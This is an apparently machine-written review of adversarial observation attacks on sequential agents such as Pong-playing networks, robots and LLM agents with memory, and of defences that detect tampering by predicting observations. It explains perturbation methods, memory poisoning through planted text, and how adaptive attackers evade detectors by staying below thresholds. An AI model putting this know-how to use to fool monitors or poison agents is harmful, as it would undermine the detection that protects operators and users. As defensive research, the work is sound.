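# Adaptive adversarial attacks on sequential agents that use memory of past observations

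## What does an agent remember, and what can an attacker change?

An adversarial attack on a sequential agent deliberately changes what the agent observes to make it act badly. A sequential agent acts step by step, and each action affects what it observes next. Examples include a program playing a video game, a robot arm, and a language model that reads email and operates software. Most such agents now use a neural network to make decisions, and a small, carefully computed change to the network's input, often too faint for a person to notice, can change its output completely.

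Researchers first studied this weakness in image classifiers, which judge each picture on its own. An agent can also use its record of earlier observations and actions, and a tampered observation may be inconsistent with that record. Several defences check for such inconsistencies. An attacker who knows about the defence can try to evade it by making the false observations consistent with each other or by corrupting the record the agent checks them against. How hard this is depends on what the agent stores and who can change it.

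### An agent that plays Pong

The agent tested is usually a program that plays Atari 2600 games from the screen image. In Pong, it moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. The console draws 60 images a second, but the agent chooses an action only once every four images, so it makes 15 decisions a second. Software turns each image it keeps into a frame, an 84 by 84 grid of grey values between 0 and 1. The agent's network receives the last four frames as one stack of 28,224 numbers and scores each available action.

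The agent sees four frames because one is not enough to show how objects are moving. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) point out that a single Pong frame shows the ball's position but not its velocity, so the agent can't tell where the paddle should go.

The example also separates the state from the observation. The *state* is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. For an Atari game, this is exactly the 128 bytes of the console's working memory. The *observation* is what the agent receives at one time step, which in this example is one frame. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, and the *return* is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less. In Pong, the return is the difference in points, from 21 for a perfect win to −21 for a total loss.

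If the chances of each next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a *Markov decision process*. If the agent gets only partial information about the state, the process is *partially observable*. Pong is partially observable from one frame, but from four frames the agent can work out everything it needs. Papers on Atari agents often call the stack of frames the "state". An attacker between the console and the agent makes the game partially observable again, because the frames no longer reliably reflect what is in the console's memory.

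### Changing the observation

Attackers can also target an agent's rewards, actions, policy or environment, as the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes. An observation attack directly changes only the observations the agent receives. At each step, the attacker adds a perturbation to the true observation and passes the result to the agent. The agent chooses its action from the altered observation, but the environment applies that action to its true state. In Pong, for example, altering a frame doesn't move the ball, so the next true frame follows from the ball's real position and may be inconsistent with the false frame before it.

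The *perturbation budget*, epsilon, limits how far the attacker may move any single number in the observation. How large a given epsilon is depends on the scale of those numbers. Atari researchers usually quote epsilon for pixel values between 0 and 1, while *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies it to raw sensor readings, so each robot task has its own budget.

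The simplest way to spend the budget is the *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM:

$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The input $x$ is the four frames, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $y$ is the policy's output, a probability for each action. The loss $J$ measures how far $y$ is from putting all its probability on the policy's most probable action. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction to change each pixel to raise this loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by epsilon in that direction. The attacker does not need to know the right move in Pong, and can instead assume that a well-trained policy already gives that move the highest probability and try to lower it.

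Such tiny steps can work because there are so many of them. If the network were a weighted sum of its inputs, the output would shift by epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights, which adds up over 28,224 inputs. Real networks are not linear, but they are often close enough to linear near a given input for the shortcut to work.

### The first attacks, in 2017

In 2017, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues) brought these methods to reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. It applied FGSM at every time step to agents trained with three different algorithms on four Atari games. In many cases an epsilon of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. That is less than a third of one grey level in an 8-bit image, so rounding the picture to 8 bits would erase the attack. The result shows how fragile the networks were, but the attacker must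 be able to alter the numbers after the software has processed the image. The paper also tested large changes to a few pixels. In Pong, the best such change painted a fake ball below the real one.

At about the same time, Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, tested how often an attacker has to act. Perturbing only every tenth frame of Pong did little damage. Computing a perturbation at every tenth frame and reusing it in the frames between worked as well as computing a new one for each frame, presumably because neighbouring frames are similar. The attack that worked best perturbed frames only when the agent's estimate of future reward was high, that is, when it was about to score. It perturbed about 120 frames per episode, roughly as many as the weak attack that perturbed only every tenth frame.

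*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) described a similar attack and a more ambitious one. The first attacked only when the policy strongly favoured one action over another, such as when the ball nears the paddle. It did as much harm as attacking every step, but attacked only about a quarter of them. The second steered the agent to a state the attacker chose. A video model predicted where different sequences of actions would lead, a planner picked the sequence that ended nearest the target, and a perturbation induced the first action of that sequence. The attacker planned again after each step. For targets up to 40 steps away, this succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of five games. It did worse in the two games with many randomly moving enemies, where the video model was less accurate. A defence that relies on predicting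 frames is likely to have trouble in such games too.

### Four kinds of memory

The word "memory" covers several different things in this literature, and an attacker's options differ for each.

The *stack of frames* is the simplest kind of memory. Each frame enters as the newest, moves back one place at each decision and drops out after four, so the stack spans a fifth of a second. It led to an early dispute about what attackers can realistically do. FGSM computes a new perturbation for the entire stack at every decision, so the same frame needs a different perturbation each time it moves back. The attacker must therefore alter frames the agent has already stored. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, objected that both Huang's group and the designers of the luring attack had assumed this power without stating it. They called it *write access* to the agent's inner workings and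 thought it too strong an assumption for realistic settings. With *read access*, which is weaker, the attacker can inspect the policy's weights and the stored frames but can alter only the observation now arriving.

In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue for the weaker assumption that an attacker cannot rewrite the agent's memory, because anyone who could would be able to wreck the agent without subtle perturbations. But their experiments also show that, in Pong, an attacker without write access can do almost as much damage. They computed one fixed pattern in advance and added it to every incoming frame, so that the agent itself stored the tampered frames. With an epsilon of 0.01, this reduced the agent's average return from 21 to −19.8. FGSM, which could rewrite the stack of stored frames, reduced it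 to −21.

A *recurrent network* keeps a running summary of its observations instead of a stack of recent frames. Hausknecht and Stone gave their agent a single frame per step and replaced one layer of the network with a long short-term memory (LSTM), a layer that carries a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, from each step to the next. At every step the layer combines the old hidden state with the new frame to produce the next hidden state, which keeps information that training has made useful but no past images. The agent could play a version of Pong in which each frame went blank with probability one half, so the hidden state evidently carried information across the gaps. An attacker's false frame leaves the stack after four decisions, but its effect on a hidden state may fade quickly or last a long time, depending on the weights.

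A third kind of memory is used to check new observations. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) store the last few frames and the agent's own actions in an *observation buffer*. A *prediction model* uses both to forecast the current frame, and the defence compares this forecast with the frame the agent receives. The buffer may hold the same frames as the policy's stack, but while a false frame in the stack can lead to a bad action, one in the buffer can distort the forecast used to check the next frame. The record of actions is harder to falsify because the agent did take them, though an attacker can provoke the actions that are recorded.

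The fourth kind is found mostly in agents built on large language models, which observe web pages, emails and the output of software tools. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the *persistent memory* of these agents as three parts: a store, a function that writes to it from whatever the model is currently reading, and a function that retrieves entries relevant to a later query. The agent largely decides what to save. The attacker in this paper can neither read nor edit the store, and works only by planting text that the agent will choose to save. In the *MemoryDojo* benchmark (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes to memory after each session and reads from it before the next, so one poisoned observation can steer many later sessions.

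| Memory | How long an observation can matter | Can an attacker read it? | Can an attacker write to it directly? | Influence through new observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack of frames | Four decisions | Yes, by recording the frames as they arrive | Only from inside the agent's software | Every new frame enters the stack |
| Hidden state | No fixed limit | Yes, by recomputing it from the weights and all past observations | Only from inside the agent's software | Every new frame alters it |
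| Buffer for a prediction model | As many steps as the model looks back | Yes, by recording frames and actions | Only from inside the agent's software | Frames enter directly, actions indirectly |
| Persistent memory | Until something deletes or replaces the entry | Usually not | Usually not | Only if the agent saves the content |

### What the attacker knows

A *threat model*, the list of things a study allows its attacker, covers both access to memory and knowledge of the policy. A *white-box* attacker has the policy's architecture and weights, so it can compute the gradients that FGSM requires. A *black-box* attacker lacks the weights, though Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that it may still know the architecture or be able to feed the policy inputs and observe the outputs. Attacks can still do serious damage without the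 weights. Huang's group trained their own policy for the same game, computed perturbations against it and used them on the victim, with weaker but often still serious effects. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2020), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mounted damaging attacks after eavesdropping only on the actions and rewards exchanged between agent and environment. The 2026 robot attack works from prerecorded demonstrations of the task.

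All of these attackers can still edit the observation itself. Xiao and colleagues suggest that an attacker might do this, for example, through malware in the software that processes camera images or by tampering with a wireless link between camera and computer. Many real attackers cannot edit observations. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) gives the example of a trader who can place orders that will appear in a rival's data feed but cannot alter anyone else's orders. The attackers in that work are opponents in simulated contests. They reliably beat strong victims just by moving in ways that disrupted the victims' play, and the attack stopped working when the victim could not see the opponent's position. Every observation in such an attack is genuine, so a check for tampering would not detect it.

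A white-box attacker knows the policy, but not necessarily the defence. Lin, Liu and colleagues tested their defence against a *static* attacker, which had the policy's weights but did not know about the defence. An *adaptive* attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. A defence can therefore do well against white-box attacks without having been tested against an adaptive one.

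An adaptive attacker usually has to evade a detector that scores how suspicious each observation is and raises an alarm when the score passes a *detection threshold*. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises the *false alarm rate*, the share of untampered observations that set off the alarm. At 15 decisions a second, a false alarm rate of 1% means nine false alarms a minute. The share of alarms that are right also depends on how common attacks are. If half of all frames are tampered with, the proportion Lin, Liu and colleagues used to measure detection, a detector that catches 90% of tampered frames with a 1% false alarm rate is right in about 99% of its alarms. If only one frame in a thousand is tampered with, the same detector is right in about 8% of them. A defender who gets too many false alarms will be tempted to raise the threshold, and an adaptive attacker who learns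 its value can treat it as a second budget, looking for the most harmful observation that scores just below it.

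## How can a predicted observation reveal an attack?

An agent can check a new frame against its record because successive observations and actions normally agree. In Pong, the ball travels in a straight line until it hits something, and the paddle goes where the agent sent it. Researchers call this agreement *temporal coherence*. Visual Foresight, a 2017 defence by Lin, Liu and colleagues, uses it by checking whether the agent would act the same way on the predicted frame as on the frame that arrived.

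The difference between a forecast and the observation that follows is called a *residual*. Later detectors also use this difference but measure it in other ways.

### One step of Visual Foresight

At time $t$, the prediction model takes the last $m$ frames and the last $m$ actions and produces a forecast $\hat{x}_t$ of the current frame. The policy $\pi$ then runs twice, once on the observed frame $x_t$ and once on the forecast. Each run gives a probability for every action $a$, and the defence adds up the differences:

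$$D = \sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid \hat{x}_t) - \pi(a \mid x_t)\big|$$

If $D$ exceeds a threshold $H$, the agent flags an attack and chooses its action from the predicted frame instead of the observed one.

Suppose a Pong agent can move up, stay or move down. Given the forecast frame, its probabilities for these actions are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which favors moving up. Given the observed frame, they are (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), which favors moving down. The absolute differences are 0.6, 0 and 0.6, so $D$ is 1.2 out of a maximum of 2. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags an attack and the agent acts on the forecast instead, so it most likely moves up. An untampered frame might give (0.65, 0.22, 0.13), for which $D$ is only 0.1.

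The prediction may be based on tampered frames, because an attacker who perturbs every frame also perturbs those stored in the observation buffer. Lin and colleagues expected this to matter little, because the perturbations are computed to fool the policy and need not fool a network that does a different task. That is reasonable if the attacker ignores the defence, but an attacker who knows about the prediction model can try to fool both networks.

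### Why compare actions and not pixels?

Comparing the two frames directly would be simpler, but the attacks are so faint that ordinary forecasting errors can hide them. Lin and colleagues used an epsilon of 0.003, less than one grey level in an 8-bit image. Even if the attacker changes all 7,056 pixels of a frame by that much, the squared differences add up to only about 0.06. If the prediction model puts the ball slightly out of place, so that four pixels are wrong by 0.5 each, the squared errors add up to 1, about 16 times as much. A pixel threshold low enough to catch the attack would therefore also flag every frame with a slightly misplaced ball.

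Pixel error also increases with changes that are irrelevant to the task. *Worth Remembering* (2026), a paper on robot memory, gives the example of leaves rustling in the wind, which produce a high prediction error in pixels no matter how often the robot has seen them.

The policy's output helps separate attacks from forecasting errors because the attacker has chosen a perturbation that strongly changes that output, whereas most forecasting errors point in no particular direction. Tekgul and colleagues found that random noise of the same size as their attacks barely reduced an agent's return. If forecasting errors behave somewhat like random noise, they usually won't change the action, while the attack will. Some forecasting errors do change it, however, because the best paddle move can be different when the forecast misplaces the ball.

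However, comparing actions misses any tampered frame that leaves the action unchanged. Such a frame does no harm at that step, but it still enters the buffer and helps produce the next forecast.

### The 2017 experiments

Lin and colleagues tested the defence on Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate each action's future reward and normally take the action with the highest estimate. To train the prediction model, the researchers recorded a million frames per game while forcing the agent to act at random 30% of the time. The random moves probably matter because an agent under attack makes moves it would not normally choose, and the model must also predict their results.

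The experiments used three attacks, all with an epsilon of 0.003. The first was FGSM, and the second was the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in smaller steps. The third, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for an effective perturbation by numerical optimisation. An attack occurred at each time step with probability one half.

The researchers compared Visual Foresight with three detectors that look at a single input. Feature squeezing smooths the image and checks whether the policy's output changes. An autoencoder compresses the input and reconstructs it, and here it had the same architecture as the prediction model without the part that handles actions. The dropout detector runs the policy network 30 times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. Visual Foresight compared favourably with all three in every game, as measured by precision (the share of alarms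 that are right) and recall (the share of attacks that set off an alarm).

Only attacks that changed the agent's action counted as positives. This is a sensible way to measure protection from immediate harm, and it suits a detector that compares actions. The scores don't measure how often the defence detected other tampered frames, including any that an attacker might insert to corrupt a later prediction.

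In another test, the attacker perturbed up to 200 frames in a row (about 13 seconds, far longer than the buffer), paused and started again. The distance $D$ still rose during the attacks and fell between them in the three games shown. So the forecasts stayed useful even when every frame used to make them was perturbed, at least for perturbations aimed at the policy.

Detection depended heavily on the accuracy of the forecasts. When the researchers ran the defence with copies of the Pong prediction model saved at six points in its training, from 40,000 to 640,000 iterations, the more accurate copies gave better detection. They considered the method suitable for simulations and controlled settings such as indoor robotics, but expected it to be hard to extend to unconstrained scenes because both appearances and the near future vary so much.

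All of these experiments used a static attacker. Lin and colleagues left adaptive attacks as an open problem, though they argued that the agent's stored frames would make such attacks harder.

### A second test with fixed patterns

Tekgul and colleagues later rebuilt Visual Foresight and tested it against attacks that add a fixed pattern to the frames. Their version predicted the fourth frame from three stored ones. The prediction replaced only part of the policy's input, and the older frames stayed as the agent had observed them. The table gives the average return in Pong over ten games with an epsilon of 0.01.

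| Attack | How the attacker makes the pattern | No defence | Visual Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Computes a new one at every decision | −21.0 | 21.0 |
| UAP-S | Computes one in advance for each place in the stack | −21.0 | 0.7 |
| UAP-O | Computes one in advance for all frames | −19.8 | 0.4 |
| OSFW | Computes one from the start of each episode | −20.0 | −19.7 |
| OSFW(U) | Computes one in advance from averaged gradients | −21.0 | −21.0 |

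Visual Foresight restored a perfect score against FGSM. Against UAP-S and UAP-O, it brought the agent roughly level with its opponent, and it made almost no difference against the other two patterns. None of these attackers had designed the pattern to beat Visual Foresight, so the defence can fail even against a static attacker.

Tekgul and colleagues note that the defence depends on accurate forecasts and a good threshold, but did not isolate the cause of these failures. They may occur because a fixed pattern survives in the older frames of the stack when the forecast replaces the newest one. The prediction model may also copy the pattern into the forecast, since the pattern is in every frame it sees. Either way, the policy could make the same mistake on both inputs, so the two action distributions would agree.

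The defence also slightly reduced the agent's performance when nobody was attacking. In Freeway, the agent's average return fell from 34 to 32, presumably because some false alarms made it act on poor forecasts.

### Acting on the forecast

A Pong agent can't just reject a suspicious image, as most detectors for image classifiers do, because the ball keeps moving while the agent waits. Lin and colleagues therefore used the predicted observation in place of the suspicious one, and their agents kept playing well even when the attacker perturbed a large share of the steps. Agents that responded to an alarm with a random move did much worse.

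The prediction is based on past frames, which may also have been attacked. If the buffer stores frames as they arrive, three attacked steps, or a fifth of a second, are enough to replace the entire history of a model that looks back three frames. This did little damage in the 2017 tests because the altered frames were still almost correct. They showed the ball in the right place and the current state of the game. An attacker who can make larger changes, or who aims small ones at the prediction model, can deprive the model of that information.

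The defence could instead store its own forecasts in the buffer in place of the suspicious frames. But then each forecast carries over the errors of the one before, and the agent gets no new information about the game while the alarm lasts. Lin and colleagues trained their model to predict at most five steps ahead, or a third of a second, which may be enough to get past a brief attack but is unlikely to be enough for a long one.

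The longer the agent acts on predictions, the more it depends on a history that may be wrong. If the forecasts are bad enough, an attacker could even benefit from setting off the alarm on purpose. Agents that keep a running summary instead of stored frames face the same danger. *ARB4WM* (2026) is a benchmark for attacks on agents with a *world model*, a prediction model that the agent also uses to represent its situation, plan or learn. It notes that a perturbed image can affect such an agent's recurrent memory and the futures it imagines, as well as its current action.

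### Other ways to measure a residual

Many later detectors compare neither pixels nor actions. They compare *latent codes*, the shorter lists of numbers into which a network compresses an image. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, used the codes inside DreamerV2, a world model that combines a summary of the past, $h_t$, with the current image, $x_t$. Their detector treats the situation as normal while this inequality holds:

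$$KL\big[p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big] \le KL\big[p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_0)\big] - KL\big[p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)\big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent code, $h_0$ is an empty history, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The left side, called the residual, measures how far the image moves the model from its prediction based on history alone. The right side measures how much the image alone helps the model, compared with having neither image nor history. In familiar situations, the residual is small and the image is informative. When something new appears, the residual tends to rise, and the image may help less because the model encodes it incorrectly.

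This rule is attractive because nobody has to choose a threshold by hand. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested it on lasting changes to the environment, such as cars that turn invisible in Freeway, not on attacks.

A residual can also mislead when several futures are possible. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on successful demonstrations of four surgical tasks. Given four past latent codes and the next four commanded actions, the model learns to turn random noise into plausible codes for the end of that period. To score a real observation, the detector runs this process backwards to find the noise that would have produced it. If that noise is very unlikely, so is the observation. The threshold for each task was the highest score in 19 successful runs.

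With the robot's wrist camera, this method caught 95.6% of 320 failed runs and raised false alarms in 2.5% of 80 successful ones. Ordinary prediction error from the same model caught 19.7% and raised false alarms in 7.5%. Huang, Cai and colleagues suggest that ordinary error penalises any outcome that differs from the forecast, even a normal one.

The record of actions also helped, and detection fell to 83.4% without it. The difference was greatest when the camera froze and kept repeating an old image. The wrist-camera detector caught nine of ten such runs with the actions and two without them, because a frozen picture looks normal by itself but doesn't fit a recent order to move. These were faults, not attacks, and the researchers warn that a history that is already abnormal may weaken the score.

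Noisy sensors make attacks harder to detect. They increase prediction errors in normal operation, so the defender has to set a higher threshold, and an attacker can then cause larger errors without being detected. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, monitored a robotic crane over 240 runs, 160 of which included a collision or a weakened motor. Their detector divides each prediction error by the model's estimate of its uncertainty, so an error counts for less when that uncertainty is high. It also checks for changes in its estimates of the crane's physical properties, such as motor strength. When ordinary cameras replaced precise motion tracking, three of the rival detectors lost nearly half of their average precision, a score that combines precision and recall, and AWARE's lead over its strongest rival grew from 3% to 26%.

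Some detectors don't forecast observations. AD3, which Tekgul and colleagues proposed, learns how often each action follows another in normal play and raises an alarm when the current episode departs too far from that pattern. It detected all five of their attacks in Pong without error. It did less well in Breakout, where an attacked agent often lost before the detector had recorded enough actions. Like cumulative alarm tests, AD3 needs evidence from many steps. Its designers acknowledge that an attacker could evade it by attacking less often, though the attack would then do less damage.

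Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, measure the residual in expected reward. Their attacker first watches the system to learn how it behaves, then takes control and sends the agent invented states. After taking action $u$ in state $x$, receiving reward $r$ and apparently arriving in state $x'$, the agent computes

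$$d = \hat{Q}(x,u) - r - \gamma \hat{V}(x')$$

$\hat{Q}$ is the agent's estimate of the future reward from that action, $\hat{V}$ is its estimate of the future reward from the new state, and $\gamma$ is the weight it gives to later rewards. If the estimates are good and the states are real, $d$ averages close to zero. The detector keeps a separate average for each state-action pair.

Let $\bar\epsilon$ be an upper limit on the error in $\hat{Q}$. In the long run, each average stays within $(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$ if there is no attack. During an attack it is at least $\Phi_{\min} - (1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$, where $\Phi_{\min}$ is the smallest error in expected reward that the attacker's model makes for any pair. The two ranges don't overlap if

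$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$$

For example, when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\bar\epsilon$ is 0.1, the alarm threshold is 0.19 and $\Phi_{\min}$ must exceed 0.38. This means the agent has to know the system better than the attacker does. If the attacker learns the system well enough, the guarantee no longer holds, however long the agent collects evidence.

### Checking against a second sensor

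All of these methods judge new information by what the agent has learned or stored. A robot may also be able to check its camera against sensors in its joints. Wang, Xu and Li (2026) did this in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* for robots controlled by models that take images and written instructions. Their detector uses the joint readings, the robot's known shape and the camera's position to calculate where the arm should appear in the picture. It then finds where the model's visual features look most like a robot arm and measures the distance between the two locations.

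A printed adversarial patch cut a real robot's successes from 19 out of 20 attempts to 5. The detector flagged the patch in all 20 attacked attempts, and masking the suspicious part of the image raised successes to 16. Another attack, tested in simulation, inserted a second, natural-looking robot arm into the image. Most image-only detectors did little better than chance against it.

Unlike Lin and colleagues, Wang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, which knew how the detector worked and designed its patch to keep the detector's score low. When the attacker gave little weight to stealth, the patch worked but the detector caught it. As the attacker gave stealth more weight, the patch became harder to detect but eventually did no more harm than random noise. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only variants of one attack on one model and one set of simulated tasks.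 The check also depends on the joint readings being genuine, and it can miss an attack that makes the robot misjudge the object it is reaching for while still seeing its own arm correctly.

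## Does it help that the attacker cannot rewrite stored observations?

Lin and colleagues expected stored frames to hinder an attacker who knew about Visual Foresight. The prediction model makes its forecast for time $t$ from the last $m$ stored frames, and the attacker can't change frames once the agent has stored them. To corrupt the forecast, the attacker must therefore start altering frames at time $t-m$, and so must alter more frames than the attack itself needs. Lin and colleagues expected this to "render the adversary easier to be spotted".

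They suggested this as a possible extension of their work but did not test it experimentally. They also considered an attacker who makes the prediction model output a frame that fools the policy, but knew of no model that could produce one.

The argument has three premises, each of which can be false: the stored frames are genuine when the attack begins, the attacker cannot change them afterwards, and altering more frames makes detection more likely.

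### How much longer must the attack last?

A Pong agent might see four frames at a time and use a prediction model to forecast the newest from the other three. It checks the first altered frame against a forecast made from three clean frames, and the second against a forecast made from two clean frames and one altered one. When the fourth altered frame arrives, the agent has no clean frames left, so the forecast is made entirely from altered ones. An attacker who wants this to happen at a particular moment must start altering frames three decisions earlier.

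How much this matters depends on how long the attacker meant to attack anyway.

| Harmful frames in a row | Total with three frames of preparation | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 300% |
| 10 | 13 | 30% |
| 200 | 203 | 1.5% |
| Every frame from the start of the game | No preparation needed | None |

Being unable to rewrite stored frames most hinders an attacker who wants to strike only once, for example when the ball is about to reach the paddle. This attacker has to alter four frames instead of one and must predict the moment in advance. Stopping is also difficult, because the last altered frame stays in the buffer for three more decisions. If that frame distorts the forecasts, the true frames that follow may set off the alarm.

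Being unable to rewrite stored observations adds little to the work of a long attack. The 200-frame attacks in the 2017 experiments would have needed only three more frames each. An attacker who starts with the first frame of the game needs no extra frames, because there are no clean frames to push out. If the software fills the empty stack with copies of the first frame, as some Atari code does, a single altered frame fills all four places.

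Even starting with clean observations in memory protects an agent only briefly. Tekgul and colleagues tested OSFW, an attack devised by Xiao and colleagues. It leaves the opening frames of each episode unchanged while averaging the policy's gradients over them, then adds the resulting pattern to later frames. The agent with Visual Foresight therefore started every game with true frames in its buffer, but it still lost by an average of 19.7 points.

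A longer buffer would force the attacker to alter more frames for a single strike, but only if the prediction model relies on the older ones. With 60 stored frames, the attacker would have to start four seconds early to replace them all. In Pong, though, the last two or three frames show where the ball is and how fast it is moving, so a well-trained model may give the rest little weight. The attacker could then alter only the recent frames.

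### Attacking only the newest frame

In its usual form, FGSM changes stored frames, which this attacker cannot do. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin point out in *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations* that it may also exceed its own perturbation budget, epsilon. Each frame stays in the stack for four decisions, so if the software keeps the altered version each time, the changes could add up to four times epsilon.

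Restricting the attacker to the newest frame did little to protect the agents. In Space Invaders, changes averaging at most 0.2 grey levels per pixel, on a scale of 255, reduced both a DQN agent and Rainbow, a stronger successor, to the score of random play. The attacker could also compute a single pattern from one recorded episode and add it to every frame. This took larger changes, typically one or two grey levels, and worked only when the attack budget limited the overall change to the image rather than the change to each pixel.

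The same researchers' CopyCAT attack aims to control the agent completely. The attacker picks a second policy that it wants the victim to imitate and prepares one pattern, called a mask, for each possible action. At every step it looks up what the second policy would do and adds the matching mask to the incoming frame. Apart from a term that keeps the mask small, Hussenot and colleagues find the mask $\delta_a$ for action $a$ by solving

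$$\max_{\delta_a}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a \mid f(o_t+\delta_a,\; o_{1:t-1}))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_a\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

Here $o_t$ is the newest frame, $o_{1:t-1}$ are the earlier ones, $f$ is the function that builds the stack, and the average runs over 10,000 recorded frames. Only the newest frame carries the mask, so the stack has one false frame and three true ones. The attacker is preparing for the case where stored frames should help the agent most.

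During an attack, the stored frames also carry masks from earlier steps. CopyCAT still made the victim take the attacker's chosen action more than 99% of the time, and a DQN under attack scored as well as the Rainbow agent it was made to copy. FGSM, restricted to the newest frame, succeeded at most about 75% of the time in Space Invaders and never reproduced the Rainbow agent's score. CopyCAT needed a fairly large epsilon of about 0.04, some 13 times the budget in the Visual Foresight experiments, and it was not tested against a detector.

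Clean stored frames protect the policy only weakly, because altering one frame in four can be enough to change the action. They can protect the agent's forecast, if it makes one.

### What happened when the victim stored the pattern itself

An attacker can also get a false history into the buffer by altering frames before the agent stores them, so no frame needs to be altered twice. Tekgul and colleagues' UAP-O attack does this with a fixed pattern. To make the pattern, the attacker watches one episode, copies the victim's network and keeps the recorded states in which the choice of action matters most. The attacker then repeatedly adjusts the pattern, aiming to change the agent's action in 95% of those states.

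The other precomputed attacks in that study are less clear evidence on this point. UAP-S and OSFW(U), like the original OSFW, use a different pattern for each position in the stack, so if the stack moves forward one frame at a time, the attacker would have to change stored frames.

The UAP-O result therefore bears most directly on the argument. At an epsilon of 0.01, Visual Foresight undid about half of the damage in Pong, raising the average return to 0.4. The defended agent lost two games out of ten, and three out of ten when Tekgul and colleagues doubled epsilon. The defence helped, but the attack pattern was computed without taking it into account. An attacker who also targeted the prediction model might do better.

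The evidence on UAP-S is harder to interpret. Tekgul and colleagues write that Visual Foresight can recover the agent's return under this attack, and report that the defended agent lost none of its ten games. But its average return was only 0.7, far short of a full recovery. The two figures are also hard to reconcile, because the winner of a finished game is at least one point ahead, so ten wins would average at least 1. Some games may have ended early, or the figures may come from different runs.

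The same study compared Visual Foresight with agents that use one frame at a time and have no forecast to check it against. These agents were trained with SA-MDP, which makes the policy less sensitive to small changes in its input. At an epsilon of 0.01, they lost no games to any of the five attacks, including OSFW and OSFW(U), which beat Visual Foresight every time. At 0.02, they lost every game to UAP-O, while the agent with Visual Foresight lost three. The SA-MDP training had prepared agents only for an epsilon of about 0.004, which may explain the sudden drop.

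### Does the attacker have enough time?

Lin and colleagues thought the speed of the task was a second source of protection, because robots work in real time, while many of the best attacks improve a perturbation over many rounds of computation. They suggested that defenders try to increase the time an attacker needs.

In Pong, a new image appears every 0.0167 seconds. The DQN agent takes about 0.0004 seconds to choose an action, which leaves the attacker roughly 0.0163 seconds if it has to keep up with every image. Tekgul and colleagues timed each of their attacks against this agent.

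| Attack | Preparation before the game | Computation during the game |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | None | 0.0013 s at each decision |
| OSFW | None | 5.3 s once per episode |
| UAP-S | 36.4 s | 0.000027 s at each decision |
| UAP-O | 138.3 s | 0.000027 s at each decision |
| OSFW(U) | 5.3 s | 0.000027 s at each decision |

An attacker with a prepared pattern only has to add it to the image, and could do so about 600 times in the time available. With OSFW, Pong would go through about 80 decisions while the attacker computed the pattern. The attacker has to freeze the game, which makes OSFW impractical.

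Tekgul and colleagues also class FGSM as too slow for real time because it takes longer than the agent takes to respond. By their own timings, though, it would finish well within the interval between two images, and Xiao and colleagues list it as a real-time attack. The obstacle to using FGSM in this setting is that it has to rewrite stored frames.

Time is a more serious problem for an attacker who lacks the policy's weights. Such an attacker can estimate the gradient by slightly raising and lowering each input number and measuring how the output changes, which takes two queries per number. A stack of 28,224 numbers would require 56,448 queries. At 0.0004 seconds per query, run one after another, a single perturbation would take more than 22 seconds.

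Xiao and colleagues get around this by computing a perturbation from a few frames and reusing it on later ones, since frames that are close in time tend to look alike. In the 2022 version, they also choose the frames that matter most to the outcome. A defender can use the same regularity to forecast the next frame.

Some attackers compute perturbations while the agent is running. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* describes an attacker that reads the current sensor values at every control step and searches for a perturbation using its own substitute for the victim's policy. The attacker changes only the incoming observation, so it needs no access to the robot's memory, but the search has to finish before the robot acts.

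An attacker trying to beat Visual Foresight would need more computation, because it would have to account for the prediction model as well as the policy. But it could do much of that computation in advance too. A time limit mainly hinders attackers who need a new perturbation for each situation.

### Do more altered frames make detection more likely?

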